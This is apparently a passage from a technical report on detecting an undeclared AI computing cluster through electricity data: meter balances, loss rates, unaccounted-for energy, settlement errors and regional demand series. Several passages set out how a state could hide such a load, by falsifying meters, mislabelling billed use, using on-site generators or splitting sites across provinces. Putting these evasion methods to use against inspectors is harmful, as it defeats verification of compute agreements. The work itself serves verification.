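Apart from small losses, the power flowing into a substation equals the power flowing out, so a false meter reading has to be consistent with the other meters to go unnoticed. Suppose lines bring 800 MW into a transmission substation and four outgoing connections take 300, 200, 200 and 100 MW. If someone alters the 300 MW customer's meter to read 100 MW, the outgoing meters add up to only 600 MW. With an error of 0.47 percent on every meter, the incoming and outgoing totals would typically differ by about 4 MW. The 200 MW gap is far outside that range, though meter error could easily explain a gap of 5 MW.

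To conceal the gap, the falsifier could lower the incoming reading as well. That reading would then disagree with the meter at the other end of the line, and the falsifier would have to keep altering meters all the way back to the power stations. Another option is to add the missing 200 MW to other customers' readings. The totals would then agree, but those customers would receive bills for electricity they had not used, unless someone also falsified the bills. (Across a whole network, the missing energy could also pass as line losses or theft.)

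Research on electricity theft uses a similar idea on a smaller scale. *EnThM* (Banerjee, Mitra and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) proposes checking smart-meter data at three levels: the building level checks homes, the neighbourhood level checks buildings, and a control centre checks neighbourhoods. At each level, the method compares consumption with averages from the current period and from a year earlier. The paper reports high accuracy on benchmark consumption data, but this is only indirect evidence of how the method would perform at transmission substations, where there are far fewer meters and one customer can dominate the total.

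Banerjee and colleagues also say that the cost of an earlier design with double metering limits its use. Cost should matter much less here, because a steady 100 MW load uses almost $44 million of electricity a year at $50 per MWh, which would pay for many meters.

An intelligence service can run the same comparison on stolen logs. If the logs balance at every substation over several months, either they are genuine or someone has falsified a large part of the grid's records. If the service has logs from only one substation, it may have nothing to compare them with.

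### Why a fall in load is ambiguous

Even accurate readings from the right meter don't by themselves show what is happening inside the building. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre load in the eastern United States dropped off the grid within seconds of a transmission fault. Alalem Albustami and colleagues study whether voltage and current at a site's connection point can reveal the cause of such a drop. The site's protection equipment may have switched some of the load to batteries or generators, or the computing may have slowed down.

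They prove that if the site's power demand doesn't depend on voltage, the two causes can be impossible to tell apart from voltage and current alone under steady conditions. A site with 80 percent of its equipment connected and running at full demand draws the same current as one with everything connected and running at 80 percent of demand.

The first fraction of a second can be more informative. Protection equipment can cut off current within tens of milliseconds, while a change in computing first has to pass through the power converters that feed the chips. The two causes are easier to tell apart when the drop is large relative to measurement noise, the protection is fast, the response to computing changes is slow, and the recorder captures rapid changes. But in one simulated site where three of ten sections disconnected, a change in computing alone could reproduce the resulting current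 with an error of less than 3 percent of the current removed. The predictions in the paper's case studies were off by up to 22 percent, so an analyst would need a much better model of the site to see the difference.

Alalem Albustami and colleagues then tested their method on 97 simulated events at two data centres and a cryptocurrency mine. With connection-point data alone, the method wrongly reported a disconnection in 47 to 86 percent of the usable events that had none, depending on the test. All of these errors occurred when computing was cut by 10 to 40 percent. With separate data on computing demand, the method made no such errors during the disturbance and one afterwards, at the mine. That data has to come from a point that keeps supplying the computers when the site switches to batteries, such as the output of the battery system. A meter at the site's entrance can't distinguish a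 disconnection from a cut in computing, because its reading falls in both cases.

Complete disconnections were a partial exception. In the two data-centre models, when every converter stopped drawing power at once, more than 99 percent of the remaining current was *reactive*, meaning it flowed back and forth without delivering energy. After a cut in computing, the share was 28 to 45 percent. Partial disconnections didn't produce such a clear difference. All of this evidence comes from simulations in which the analysts knew the electrical properties of the surrounding grid, and the method still needs field tests.

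The paper covers events lasting seconds, but a similar ambiguity would affect longer checks on a declared cluster. If an agreement required a 300 MW site to shut down most of its chips and the substation reading fell to 60 MW, the chips might have stopped, or on-site generators might be supplying the other 240 MW. The same generators could make the site look like a 60 MW load from the day it opened. An inspector would have to meter the generators too, or measure the power that reaches the chips.

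## Transmission losses and unaccounted-for energy

An unrecorded load shows up only in the difference between electricity supplied and recorded use, which also includes heat losses, theft and meter errors. To find a 100 MW cluster this way, an analyst needs to know how large the difference would be without the cluster and how much the difference normally varies.

### Measured and modelled losses

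A high-voltage network has relatively few entry and exit points, with good meters at most of them, so its operator can find losses by subtraction. In Britain, the adjustment for transmission losses is calculated from metered data for each half-hour, according to Elexon's *Issue 119 Workgroup 1* (2025). Losses on distribution networks are harder to measure because these networks serve millions of customers, and utilities read some of those meters only a few times a year. British companies therefore forecast distribution losses and apply fixed values that depend on the customer's meter and type of connection.

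These forecasts cover *technical losses*, the energy turned to heat in lines and transformers. *Unaccounted-for energy* is the supply left after subtracting metered use and estimated technical losses. AEMO's *Calculation and Allocation of Unaccounted for Energy (UFE)* (2022), a fact sheet from Australia's energy market operator, gives an example. An area receives 100 kWh from the transmission network and passes 9 kWh to a neighbouring area. Its customers' metered use, scaled up for modelled losses, is 90 kWh, which leaves 1 kWh unaccounted for.

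Any error in the loss model carries over into the estimate of unaccounted-for energy. Suppose a province receives 20 GW and the model puts technical losses at 4 percent, or 800 MW. If that estimate is off by a tenth, the figure for unaccounted-for energy is off by 80 MW, almost as much as a small AI cluster uses.

### Why extra load raises losses twice as fast

Heat in a wire rises with the square of the current. At a fixed voltage, the current rises in proportion to the power, so losses L depend on the power P roughly as

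L = k × P²

where k is a constant for the network. The average loss is L/P = kP. The loss from one additional megawatt is the slope of the curve, 2kP, which is twice the average. On a network that loses 4 percent on average, an extra 100 MW therefore adds about 8 MW of losses.

This figure is rough. Transformers lose some energy whenever they are switched on, and that part doesn't grow with load. The added loss also depends on location. A cluster beside a power station adds little heat, while one at the far end of a busy line may add much more than 8 MW.

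Because losses rise with the square of the load, they can also change when no load is hidden. A province that draws a constant 20 GW and loses 5 percent would lose about 5.3 percent if it drew 15 GW half the time and 25 GW the other half, although the total energy would be the same. The average of 15² and 25² is 425, while 20² is 400.

Real demand swings more than that. Shanghai used 208.9 TWh in 2025, an average of about 24 GW, but its summer peak reached 42.2 GW (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization, *上海电力供应环境可持续性关键绩效指标报告（2025 年度）*, 2026). The largest gap between the grid's peak and trough was 17.2 GW, up 3.8 percent from the year before. A hot summer could plausibly raise the loss rate as much as a small hidden cluster would.

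### The loss-rate test

The *loss rate* is the share of electricity supplied that nobody records as delivered:

loss rate = (supply − recorded use) / supply

If a province is supplied with 20 GW and loses 1 GW, its loss rate is 5.0 percent. If a cluster then draws an unrecorded 100 MW and generation rises to match, the province receives 20.1 GW, of which 1.1 GW is unaccounted for, and the rate rises to about 5.5 percent. An unrecorded 1 GW would raise the rate to 2/21, or about 9.5 percent, and the additional heat lost in the wires would bring it closer to 10 percent.

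The next table applies the same calculation to real systems. For simplicity, it uses a 5 percent loss rate everywhere, leaves out the additional heat and treats reported consumption as supply. ERCOT (2026) reports that customers on the Texas grid used more than 488 TWh in 2025. China used 10,368 TWh that year, according to China Information News' *2025年全社会用电量首超10万亿千瓦时* (2026).

| System | Average demand | Rise from an unrecorded 100 MW | Rise from an unrecorded 1 GW | Smallest detectable load |
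|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example province | 20 GW | 0.47 points | 4.5 points | 120 MW |
| Shanghai | 24 GW | 0.40 points | 3.8 points | 140 MW |
| Texas (ERCOT) | 56 GW | 0.17 points | 1.7 points | 330 MW |
| China | 1,184 GW | 0.008 points | 0.08 points | 7 GW |

The last column also assumes that an analyst can predict each year's loss rate with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. Multiplying this by 2.8, as in the earlier detection formula, gives a smallest detectable rise of 0.56 points. The 0.2 figure is illustrative and may be too high for China as a whole, because errors in different provinces partly cancel. But even with a standard error of 0.05 points, the smallest detectable extra load nationwide would be about 1.8 GW.

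China's official loss rate, which the government publishes to two decimal places, fell from nearly 6 percent in 2019 to about 4.5 percent in 2023, or roughly a third of a point a year. On the present system, a third of a point equals nearly 4 GW. An unrecorded 1 GW cluster would make one year's fall about a quarter smaller, and an analyst could easily attribute that to a slow year for grid improvements. An unrecorded load of 100 MW might not change the second decimal place.

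Provincial loss rates are therefore far more useful than the national one, if an observer can get them. A 100 MW cluster split among several sites in one province would raise that province's rate as much as a single site would. Splitting it among 20 provinces the size of the example would hide it very well, because 5 MW raises each province's rate by only about 0.02 percentage points.

### Unaccounted-for energy in Australia

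Unaccounted-for energy should be a more sensitive measure than the loss rate because the analyst has already subtracted the expected heat losses. AEMO publishes it for each *local area*, usually one distribution company's network. AEMO's *UFE Focus Group Meeting* (2022) gives figures for seven areas by day of the week between October 2021 and April 2022. The table shows the lowest and highest weekday figures as a percentage of loss-adjusted consumption.

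| Local area | As first reported | After adding missing boundary data |
|---|---|---|
| AusNet | −0.1 to 1.1 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| CitiPower | −1.9 to −1.2 | −0.2 to 0.7 |
| Jemena | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Powercor | 0.6 to 1.6 | −0.2 to 0.7 |
| United Energy | −0.4 to −0.1 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Ergon | 1.6 to 2.3 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| Essential Energy | −1.7 to −1.1 | −1.0 to 0.0 |

A negative figure means customers apparently used more than the network received. This is physically impossible, so the data or the loss model must be wrong. Much of the error here arose because AEMO had no readings from 21 connection points on the boundaries between areas. Adding those readings moved CitiPower from clearly negative to roughly zero and lowered Ergon's figures by more than half a point.

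The corrections for Ergon and Essential Energy were equal and opposite. On Fridays, for example, adding the boundary data lowered Ergon's unaccounted-for energy by about 332,000 units and raised Essential Energy's by the same amount. (The slides give no units, but the totals make sense as kilowatt-hours per day, which would make this correction about 14 MW.) A hidden cluster would raise unaccounted-for energy in one area without lowering it next door, so comparing neighbouring areas is an easy way to rule out false alarms caused by missing boundary data.

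If the units are kilowatt-hours per day, an unrecorded 100 MW load would be obvious. It would add 2.4 million kWh a day, while the highest weekday figure for any of the seven areas was about 886,000. A 6 MW site would add 144,000, which is smaller than several of the boundary corrections.

A 100 MW cluster would probably not appear in these figures, since it would normally connect to the transmission network. AEMO's fact sheet explains that most sites connected this way belong to separate areas whose unaccounted-for energy should always be zero. There is no distribution network between the supply meter and the customer, so there is nothing to compare. If such a site's meter read too low, the missing energy would presumably show up as higher transmission losses.

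According to AEMO, unaccounted-for energy may come from theft, faulty meters, wrong loss factors, estimates for unmetered devices, and the conversion of less frequent readings into five-minute values. AEMO couldn't say how much each contributed to the 2021–22 figures because complete metering data became available only in late April 2022.

Early figures also contain errors that later ones correct. In the preliminary data for week 19 of 2022, unaccounted-for energy jumped halfway through the week in two local areas, as it would if a new cluster had started drawing power. Both jumps disappeared in the next version of the data, one because AEMO corrected the set-up of a boundary connection and the other because better meter data arrived.

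AEMO still publishes this data series, and anyone can download it. Going by the release dates in AEMO's *Unaccounted for Energy (UFE) Information and Reports*, final figures appear about six weeks after each four-week block ends, and revised figures after about eight months. AEMO also publishes an annual report on trends over a rolling 24 months. AEMO's *UFE Reporting Guidelines Consultation Final Report* provides for a median, an average, and upper and lower limits for each area's weekly figures. These statistics are close to what an analyst would need to estimate each area's detection limit.

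### Britain's growing discrepancy

Britain does the same accounting in a different form. Each of its 14 regions has a *group correction factor*, a multiplier that scales estimated consumption so the total matches the energy entering the region. If 1,020 MWh enters in a half-hour and recorded use plus modelled losses come to 1,000 MWh, the factor is 1.02, assuming it applies to all of the region's consumption. For most of the scheme's history, though, it applied only to customers whose meters didn't record each half-hour.

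Ofgem's *Energy price cap methodology* (2025), a consultation by the British energy regulator, reports that the factors were very close to 1 when Ofgem designed its price cap in 2018 but have since risen. Ofgem calculated an average uplift of 1.46 percent for the two financial years to March 2025, or 146 MW for every 10 GW of demand that the factors scale. It cites Elexon's list of possible causes, which includes outdated assumptions about when households use electricity, missing or estimated readings, theft, wrong loss factors and poor metering of small generators. An industry group began investigating in July 2025.

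This is the *drift* that limits detection in long demand records, but here it appears after analysts have subtracted the expected losses. Some of it may come from the modelled losses, which use data from three years earlier and so lag behind changes in the network.

False reports of generation can also raise the factors. Utility Week describes how Octopus, an energy supplier, reported exports much larger than its customers could have produced. This raised other suppliers' bills, and they got back at least £49 million when the error was corrected. The records appeared to show missing consumption because they included electricity that was never generated.

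Britain's routine check can miss a 100 MW load. Elexon's *GSP Group Correction Factors data from the Trading Operations Report* treats a correction factor between 0.9 and 1.1 as reasonable, and values outside that range lead to an investigation, according to minutes from the Joint Office of Gas Transporters (2021). If a region's scaled demand averages 1,500 MW and its factor is normally 1, an unrecorded 100 MW load would raise the factor to about 1.07, which is within the range. At night, when scaled demand might fall to 800 MW, the same load would raise the factor to about 1.13 and prompt an investigation.

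### How long large errors lasted

Two metering faults give a better idea of what British monitoring catches in practice. In each, a current transformer at a substation supplying London or the South East was connected backwards, so the meters recorded power entering the region as power leaving it. According to New Power's *‘Reverse connection’ at transfomer leaves electricity market unwinding £117.5M settlement errors*, the London fault affected 798 GWh between June 2021 and February 2022, an average of about 135 MW over those eight months, which is as much as a small AI cluster uses. The South East fault affected 122 GWh over two years, or about 7 MW.

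Analysts at Elexon noticed both faults by monitoring the Annual Demand Ratio, an indicator tracked for all 14 regions, according to Elexon's *Update on investigations into Settlement errors at two GSP groups*. Site visits then confirmed the cause. The episode suggests that an error of about 135 MW in one region can go uncorrected for eight months, even with skilled staff watching and £100 million at stake, and that an error of 7 MW can last for years.

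These faults had the opposite effect to a hidden load, because they made supply look too low. If someone had been taking an unrecorded 135 MW in London at the same time, the two would have cancelled out on average and the region's energy accounts would have looked normal. A state could try to do this deliberately, although the falsified supply reading would have to agree with other meters on the transmission network, as described in the previous section.

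In Texas, ERCOT calculates unaccounted-for energy for each settlement interval and shares the cost among the loads. ERCOT's *M-D083024-01 An EPS Meter was incorrectly stopped in the Settlement System* (2024) describes an error at a site that had a generator but also drew power from the grid. From 15 November 2023, the settlement system wrongly ignored the site's load reading, and some of its consumption counted as unaccounted-for energy until 2 January 2024. ERCOT identified the mistake on 28 June, more than seven months after it began.

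Final settlement figures take months to produce. Britain's settlement runs normally take 14 months, and the South East fault went back so far that Elexon had to raise a formal dispute to correct it. The dates in ERCOT's *Impact Analysis for Software error Identified in Settlement System* (2024) suggest that the last scheduled settlement in Texas comes about six months after the day it covers. An inspector who waits for final figures might therefore learn of a load six months or more after it appeared, while one who uses preliminary figures will have to investigate more false alarms.

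Missing energy is easier to notice when somebody has to pay for it. In *Ofgem to amend half-hourly ‘Group Correction Factors’ from 5 May 2026*, Drax, which supplies businesses, complains that changes to the British system made large customers with accurate meters pay for electricity they hadn't used. Drax asked for a rule change. A large unrecorded cluster would lead to similar complaints in a competitive market. In a country where one state company supplies everybody and absorbs the cost, there may be nobody with a reason to complain.

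### Unrecorded use and misdescribed use

The tests so far apply to *unrecorded* use, meaning electricity that leaves the network without entering anybody's account. If a government instead has the cluster metered and billed under a false description, the load barely affects the loss rate. In the example province, where losses average 5 percent, billing the 100 MW leaves only about 10 MW of additional heat in the remainder. The loss rate rises from 5.00 to about 5.03 percent, compared with 5.5 percent if the load were unrecorded. Unaccounted-for energy doesn't rise at all if the loss model allows for the additional heat.

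A cluster inside a power station's fence could be falsely described as equipment the station needs to run, without involving a separate customer. Net generation excludes such use, so neither supply nor losses would include the cluster. An observer could still compare the station's own use with that of similar stations, but this requires plant-level data, not data on network losses.

A state that controls its utilities would probably find it easier to mislabel a cluster's electricity use than to leave it unrecorded, since mislabeling doesn't require tampering with a meter. Unrecorded use is more likely when the operator is also deceiving the utility, as electricity thieves do, though cryptocurrency miners have also obtained metered power under false labels. A state might still keep a cluster out of its sales records if it expected foreign analysts to study sales by industry more closely than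 losses. It could also publish a false loss rate, which would fool a reader of public data but not an intelligence service with the internal supply and sales figures.

A normal loss rate in a 20 GW province is therefore decent evidence against an unrecorded gigawatt of load on its grid, provided that the supply and sales figures are genuine, but almost no evidence against a gigawatt of load that a customer pays for. An inspector could find such a load only by checking whether each of the province's largest customers does what its account describes.

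## Hourly and daily demand data for regions

An outsider who cannot get substation readings can often still get demand totals for a whole region. Many grid operators publish hourly totals within a day, free of charge. A cluster that draws power from the grid should raise one of these totals.

### Public data in the United States

In the United States, a *balancing authority* keeps supply and demand matched in one area. It may be a single utility or a grid operator that covers several states. EIA publishes hourly reports from 65 of these authorities on the website described in *Hourly information on U.S. electricity supply, demand, and flows now available*. The authorities report on Form EIA-930, which dates from July 2015. According to Catalyst Cooperative's guide, *EIA Form 930*, the form covers demand, a day-ahead demand forecast, net generation, and flows to and from each neighbour. Since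 July 2018, some of the larger authorities have also reported demand by subregion. EIA (2016) lists totals for 13 larger regions and for the country apart from Alaska and Hawaii.

Because the authorities calculate demand from generation and net exports, an error in either number carries over into demand.

A second source goes back further but is published with a longer delay. Utilities and balancing authorities report their hourly demand once a year to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) on Form 714. Catalyst Cooperative's *FERC Form 714* covers 2006 to 2025. Catalyst Cooperative also uses the service territories that utilities report to link the filings to counties, so an analyst could list the counties where an unexplained load might be.

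*Estimating Sleep & Work Hours from Alternative Data* (2020) used Form 714 data to estimate when people in US cities sleep and work. It matched cities to 26 balancing areas, but some cities made up little more than 5 percent of their balancing area.

### Public data elsewhere

European Union law requires grid operators to publish demand on a shared website, the ENTSO-E Transparency Platform, within about an hour after the period covered. The readings are 15 to 60 minutes apart and appear alongside day-ahead forecasts. Operators report by *bidding zone*, an area with a single wholesale price. A cluster would be much easier to notice in one of Sweden's four zones than in Germany, which shares one large zone with Luxembourg.

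Singapore's Energy Market Authority publishes half-hourly demand going back to 2004. Dhar, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *A Stability-Driven Framework for Long-Term Hourly Electricity Demand Forecasting*, explain that there have been two series since 2014. One counts demand on registered power stations, and the other adds the demand that consumers meet with their own generators. The difference between them is a public measure of on-site generation, which few other places offer. It would include the output of a cluster's own gas turbines if the owner reported it.

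India's national grid operator publishes a daily report listing each state's energy supply, peak demand and any shortage. The report counts the energy customers received, so a state that ends its power cuts can look as if it has gained a large new customer.

China publishes much less. The National Energy Administration releases total consumption once a month, divided into broad sectors, and officials announce record peaks during heat waves. China has no routine public series of hourly demand by province. Some provincial electricity markets give load data to registered participants, but a foreign analyst can't count on getting it. The methods in this section therefore work best in countries that publish hourly data freely. Using them in China would mostly require an intelligence service with internal grid data.

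### Faults in the data

Ruggles, Farnham and colleagues (2020), in *Developing reliable hourly electricity demand data through screening and imputation*, checked four years of EIA-930 data and found that 2.2 percent of hourly values were missing and another 0.5 percent were implausible or suspicious. Most gaps were in small and medium-sized areas. One small authority in the Ohio Valley had no value for 34 percent of hours, and more than 16 percent of the values it did report repeated the previous hour's, sometimes for hundreds of hours in a row.

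EIA did little to correct this. When Ruggles and colleagues wrote, it treated a value as anomalous only if it was missing, negative, zero or at least 1.5 times the authority's past maximum. Demand on the grid run by PJM, which covers a large area between New Jersey and Chicago, peaked at 151.6 GW between 2017 and 2021, so a reading of 220 GW could have passed as normal. EIA also replaced anomalous values only when it added areas together, and left each authority's own series as reported.

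Missing hours probably don't matter much to someone looking for a steady load. Ruggles and colleagues filled the gaps with estimates based on neighbouring areas and adjacent hours, and these estimates were too high by an average of 0.33 percent, or about 50 MW in a 15 GW area. Since they replaced only 2.6 percent of hours, this would raise the area's long-run average by about 1.3 MW.

Changes in what the series covers are more serious, because they can look like a new load. The Ohio Valley authority became part of PJM on 1 December 2018. Its demand averaged less than 0.5 GW, but an analyst unaware of the merger could mistake the step in PJM's demand for a cluster. Catalyst Cooperative notes that many other small authorities have merged into larger ones.

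Commercial arrangements can also change which area reports demand. Under a *pseudo-tie*, two authorities treat electricity as if it flowed between them, although no line directly connects them. EIA wants authorities to report only physical flows. According to Catalyst Cooperative, reports that included such arrangements could leave out demand inside an area or count demand outside it. A cluster might therefore not appear in the data for the area where it is located.

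Output from rooftop solar panels and other generators on local distribution networks usually doesn't count towards an authority's generation. When households install more panels, reported demand falls even if people use as much electricity as before. This decline could offset part of a growing cluster's load.

Areas can also overlap. Adding up all the Form 714 filings can count the same customers twice, because both utilities and balancing authorities file the form. In Europe, the same load can appear in totals for a country, a bidding zone and an operator's control area.

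Even clock changes cause errors. Older data from ISO New England, the grid operator for six northeastern states, show zero demand for the hour skipped in spring. *Calculating Great Britain's half-hourly electrical demand from publicly available data* (2020) publishes two versions of its series, one with the original errors and one with estimates in their place. Keeping both is good practice when studying a suspected load, since cleaning can create or remove small changes. Catalyst Cooperative's *Timeseries Imputation* likewise provides the reported values alongside its corrections to the two US data sets.

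These faults are accidental. A government could also deliberately subtract a steady 300 MW from the demand it publishes for every hour, but it would have to subtract the same amount from reported generation or add it to reported exports.

### Forecast errors as a measure of noise

The difference between a region's forecast and actual demand is a convenient measure of how unpredictable that demand is. The EIA and European series contain both numbers, so anyone can calculate it.

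Nikseresht tested a forecasting model on nine years of data from New England and three from PJM. Its average error was 1.56 percent in New England and 2.13 percent in PJM, or about 230 MW and 1.9 GW at average demand. The model used the temperatures that actually occurred. Grid operators have to predict the weather, so their errors with the same model would be larger.

A steady load is harder to detect when errors last for many hours, because averaging over a day then cancels less of the error. In New England, the root-mean-square hourly error was 338 MW. Nikseresht estimates that correlation between hours makes the error in the daily average 3.36 times as large as it would be if the hourly errors were independent, or about 230 MW instead of 338/√24 = 69 MW. In PJM the factor is 3.85, and the daily error is about 2.1 GW instead of the 540 MW expected from independent errors. About half of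 the variance in New England's hourly errors, and more in PJM's, therefore comes from errors that last all day.

The model also adjusts to recent demand, so it would gradually adjust to a cluster too. When Nikseresht removed this adjustment, the average error rose by 55 percent in New England (over four test years) and 64 percent in PJM. The next table applies these increases to the daily errors and gives the smallest detectable load with 90 days of data on each side of a known date. The calculation assumes no drift and the same correlation between days as in the invented region. The figures for the three New England states use errors from 2016 and the ratios for New England as a whole.

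| Area | Typical hourly error | Typical daily error | Daily error without recent demand | Smallest detectable load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 2,650 MW | 2,080 MW | 3,420 MW | 4,300 MW |
| New England | 338 MW | 230 MW | 360 MW | 450 MW |
| Connecticut | 106 MW | 73 MW | 112 MW | 140 MW |
| Maine | 38 MW | 26 MW | 40 MW | 50 MW |
| Rhode Island | 27 MW | 19 MW | 29 MW | 36 MW |

The last two columns are probably too low, because the calculation assumes that the adjustment shrinks all errors equally, when it mostly removes errors that last for days. Even so, demand by state or subregion is much more useful than a total for the whole grid. An analyst with only PJM's total would miss a 1 GW cluster, while one with separate data for Maine or Rhode Island could notice 100 MW.

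Drift in demand will raise all of these limits. One of Nikseresht's comparison models used weather and the calendar but no trend or recent demand. Its average error in New England grew from 1.80 percent in 2008 to 5.86 percent in 2016, or from roughly 260 MW to 860 MW, even though Nikseresht retrained it every year. The error grew because demand had moved away from its historical level and the model couldn't account for the change.

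An inspector who suspects that a cluster has been running for years needs a baseline forecast made from data recorded before it opened. Dhar and colleagues made long-range forecasts by predicting each year's total demand from economic output and dividing it among the hours according to past patterns. For Singapore, the average hourly error five years ahead was at most 6.87 percent, or about 390 MW on demand of 5.7 GW. The errors two years ahead were 6.81 percent for Belgium and 5.64 percent for Bulgaria. Some of the hourly error would cancel out over a year, but any error in the predicted annual total would remain.

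### Small changes that researchers have found

Economists have used demand data to measure effects much smaller than these errors. The best-known example is the effect of daylight saving time, which governments introduced partly to save electricity on lighting. Havranek, Herman and Irsova (2018) collected 162 estimates from 44 studies and found an average saving of 0.34 percent on days when daylight saving applied. Savings were larger far from the equator, and daylight saving increased electricity use in some subtropical regions.

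In New England, 0.34 percent of average demand is 50 MW, a ninth of the limit in the table above. That percentage is an average from many studies, whose researchers knew when the clocks changed and which hours to look at, since daylight saving mostly affects mornings and evenings. Nobody found the effect by searching one region's total for an unexplained change.

Kellogg and Wolff (2008) used an even better design. In 2000, parts of Australia started daylight saving about two months early because of the Sydney Olympics. South Australia, which had similar weather and economic conditions, kept to its usual date and so served as a comparison group. Kellogg and Wolff also compared mornings and evenings with midday, when the clock change should have little effect. They found that the extension lowered evening demand but raised morning demand, and saved no electricity overall.

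An analyst looking for a secret cluster generally has none of these advantages. The analyst knows neither the start date nor the region, which raises the alarm threshold. The cluster adds the same number of megawatts to every hour of the day, leaving no unaffected hours for comparison. A neighbouring region can serve as a comparison group, but the analyst has to guess which of the two has the cluster. A cluster may also open only once, so the analyst may not have repeated events to measure, as there are with twice-yearly clock changes.

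Outside information can restore some of these advantages. If satellite images show that a large building near a substation received its cooling equipment in May, an analyst can test whether demand in that region rose soon afterwards. This is much easier than searching every region and month.

The lockdowns of 2020 had a much larger effect. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2020* reported that full lockdowns reduced electricity demand by 20 percent or more in several countries. The effect in PJM was smaller. Nikseresht used data from Ruan and colleagues' *A Cross-Domain Approach to Analyzing the Short-Run Impact of COVID-19* (2020), which combines electricity records with weather and COVID-19 cases. Nikseresht's detector estimated that PJM's demand fell by 3.9 GW, or 4.4 percent of average demand, from 9 March, but it raised the alarm only on 5 April, 27 days later. It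 dated the recovery to 2 June and detected it on 22 June.

The detector had no information about the lockdowns, so this is a fair test of a blind search. The result suggests that a single cluster in PJM would be hard to notice quickly, because the change was as large as four 1 GW clusters and began within weeks.

Lockdowns also changed when people used electricity. EIA found that the usual morning rise in demand came later and was less steep in Seattle and in Portland General Electric's area in Oregon. An analyst who knows to expect a change like this can use it as evidence in addition to the daily total. A steady load would instead slightly flatten the whole daily demand curve.

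### Breaks in New England and PJM

Nikseresht also looked for lasting shifts, or breaks, in the full records, which cover about 14 years for New England and nearly five for PJM. The method that estimates breaks and long memory together found four breaks in New England and one in PJM. A standard method that does not account for long memory found six in each, the maximum allowed.

| Grid | Estimated date | 95% interval | Change in level | Change per °C of heating need | Change per °C of cooling need |
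|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | 28 Nov 2003 | ±26 days | +200 MW | +21 MW | +96 MW |
| New England | 14 Sep 2008 | ±11 days | −30 MW | −23 MW | −328 MW |
| New England | 15 Jul 2009 | ±18 days | −300 MW | +23 MW | +328 MW |
| New England | 14 Jun 2014 | ±44 days | −570 MW | +23 MW | +45 MW |
| PJM | 10 May 2019 | ±21 days | −3,880 MW | +4 MW | +103 MW |

Demand's response to temperature changed at the same time as the 30 MW shift in 2008, so the shift doesn't show that the method can find a 30 MW cluster. On a day 15 °C below the temperature at which heating starts, lower heating demand adds 15 °C × 23 MW/°C = 345 MW to the 30 MW fall, for a total of about 375 MW. The interval for this break includes the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, so the method probably detected the start of the recession.

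The other level changes need the same caution. In July 2009 the level fell by 300 MW but heating demand per °C rose by 23 MW, so the two changes cancel on a day about 13 °C below the heating threshold. The evidence for the fourth break is weak, since a model with three breaks fitted New England's data almost as well.

A steady cluster should change the level of demand and leave its response to temperature nearly the same, apart from some extra cooling in summer. None of the New England breaks clearly has this pattern. The PJM break comes closer, at least in winter, but demand fell, and Nikseresht doesn't link it to a known event. If PJM's demand can shift by almost 4 GW without an obvious cause, an unexplained rise of 1 GW there would be weak evidence of a hidden cluster.

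Finding a break in a finished record is also easier than noticing it as it happens. Nikseresht ran the live detector on New England data from 2008 to 2016, a period that includes three of the four breaks. None of its 11 alarms came within two months of the estimated dates of those breaks, so it apparently missed even the 570 MW fall in 2014. Eight alarms matched storms and the recoveries after them. The smallest shift that raised an alarm was 430 MW, and it had no documented cause.

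In PJM, three of the five alarms from 2019 to 2021 had no documented cause. These three had estimated sizes of 3.1 to 6.6 GW, and two of them were falls in demand. Some may reflect real events that nobody listed, but an agency using this detector would still have to investigate all three.

### Separating sectors within total demand

A steady load also flattens the daily pattern of demand. In Singapore, demand at 5 a.m. on a Tuesday is normally about 80 percent of the average. If the system averages 6 GW, another 100 MW around the clock would raise that to 80.4 percent, and another 1 GW would raise it to 83 percent. Dhar and colleagues consider Singapore's hourly pattern very stable, but they put its overall variation between 2004 and 2022 at 4.24 percent. The 1 GW cluster would change the 5 a.m. figure by less than that, about 3.5 percent of its value. Consecutive years may be more alike,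 which would make a sudden change easier to see.

Koechlin, Bovera and colleagues (2025), in *A Blind Source Separation Framework to Monitor Sectoral Power Demand*, use the shape of the whole day to estimate how much electricity households, services and industry consume. They worked with hourly demand for all of Italy. They first divided each day's curve by the day's total, which leaves only its shape, and then treated each shape as a mixture of a few basic profiles:

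daily shape ≈ c₁S₁ + c₂S₂ + … + c₅S₅

Each S is a profile that stays the same from day to day. Each c is that profile's share on a given day, and the shares add up to 1. Industry has one profile, while households and services have two each because their habits change with the season.

Many sets of profiles could fit the data, so the method needs outside information. Koechlin and colleagues required the results for 2021 and 2022 to match estimates of each sector's monthly consumption, which they derived from annual totals and monthly indicators. They ran the calculation from 1,000 random starting points and kept the 271 solutions that fitted best. The industrial profile was nearly the same in all of them, but the household and services profiles varied considerably.

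Koechlin and colleagues then applied the profiles to 2023 without using any sector data for that year. Their estimates of monthly consumption correlated with the official indicators at 0.97 for industry and services and 0.95 for households. A standard forecast based only on the previous two years of each indicator did about as well. They had no hourly or daily sector data to check their results against.

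The study didn't test whether the method could isolate a single steady load, and it probably couldn't, because every sector has some constant demand. If households never use less than 60 percent of their average, that 60 percent has the same flat shape as a data centre's demand. An analyst can add a flat profile for clusters, but the calculation could then also assign demand from refrigerators, street lights and steel furnaces to it. Demand data alone wouldn't show how much belonged to each.

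The correlations for 2023 also wouldn't show if the method missed a constant gigawatt in the industrial sector, because adding the same amount to every month leaves a correlation unchanged. The sector totals are another problem, because if the cluster's owner has an account as an ordinary factory, the cluster's consumption is already part of the industrial total that the method has to match.

An analyst could look for year-to-year growth in the flat part of demand. This is similar to tracking the night-time minimum and has the same drawbacks. Separating demand by sector might help by removing some of the seasonal changes in household demand, but nobody has shown how much this would lower the detection limit.

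Data centres may also be less steady than this approach assumes. *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (Pan, Alexakis and Konstantinou, 2026) models 11 data centres in Texas at their projected 2030 capacities. When the operators ignored electricity prices, combined demand stayed between 6.08 and 7.18 GW over a week. When they moved work to cheaper hours and sites, it peaked at more than 9.2 GW, and demand at a single site could change by 1.6 GW from one hour to the next. Swings that large would probably make the load easier to notice. An operator trying to hide a cluster could make its demand rise and fall with the region's. This would look like ordinary growth, but it would leave expensive chips idle every night.

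## Published provincial and national statistics

Where nobody publishes hourly demand, including most of China, analysts using public data have to rely on monthly and annual totals. These totals are free and often go back decades, but they combine a cluster's consumption with that of a whole province or country, and the government under suspicion compiles them.

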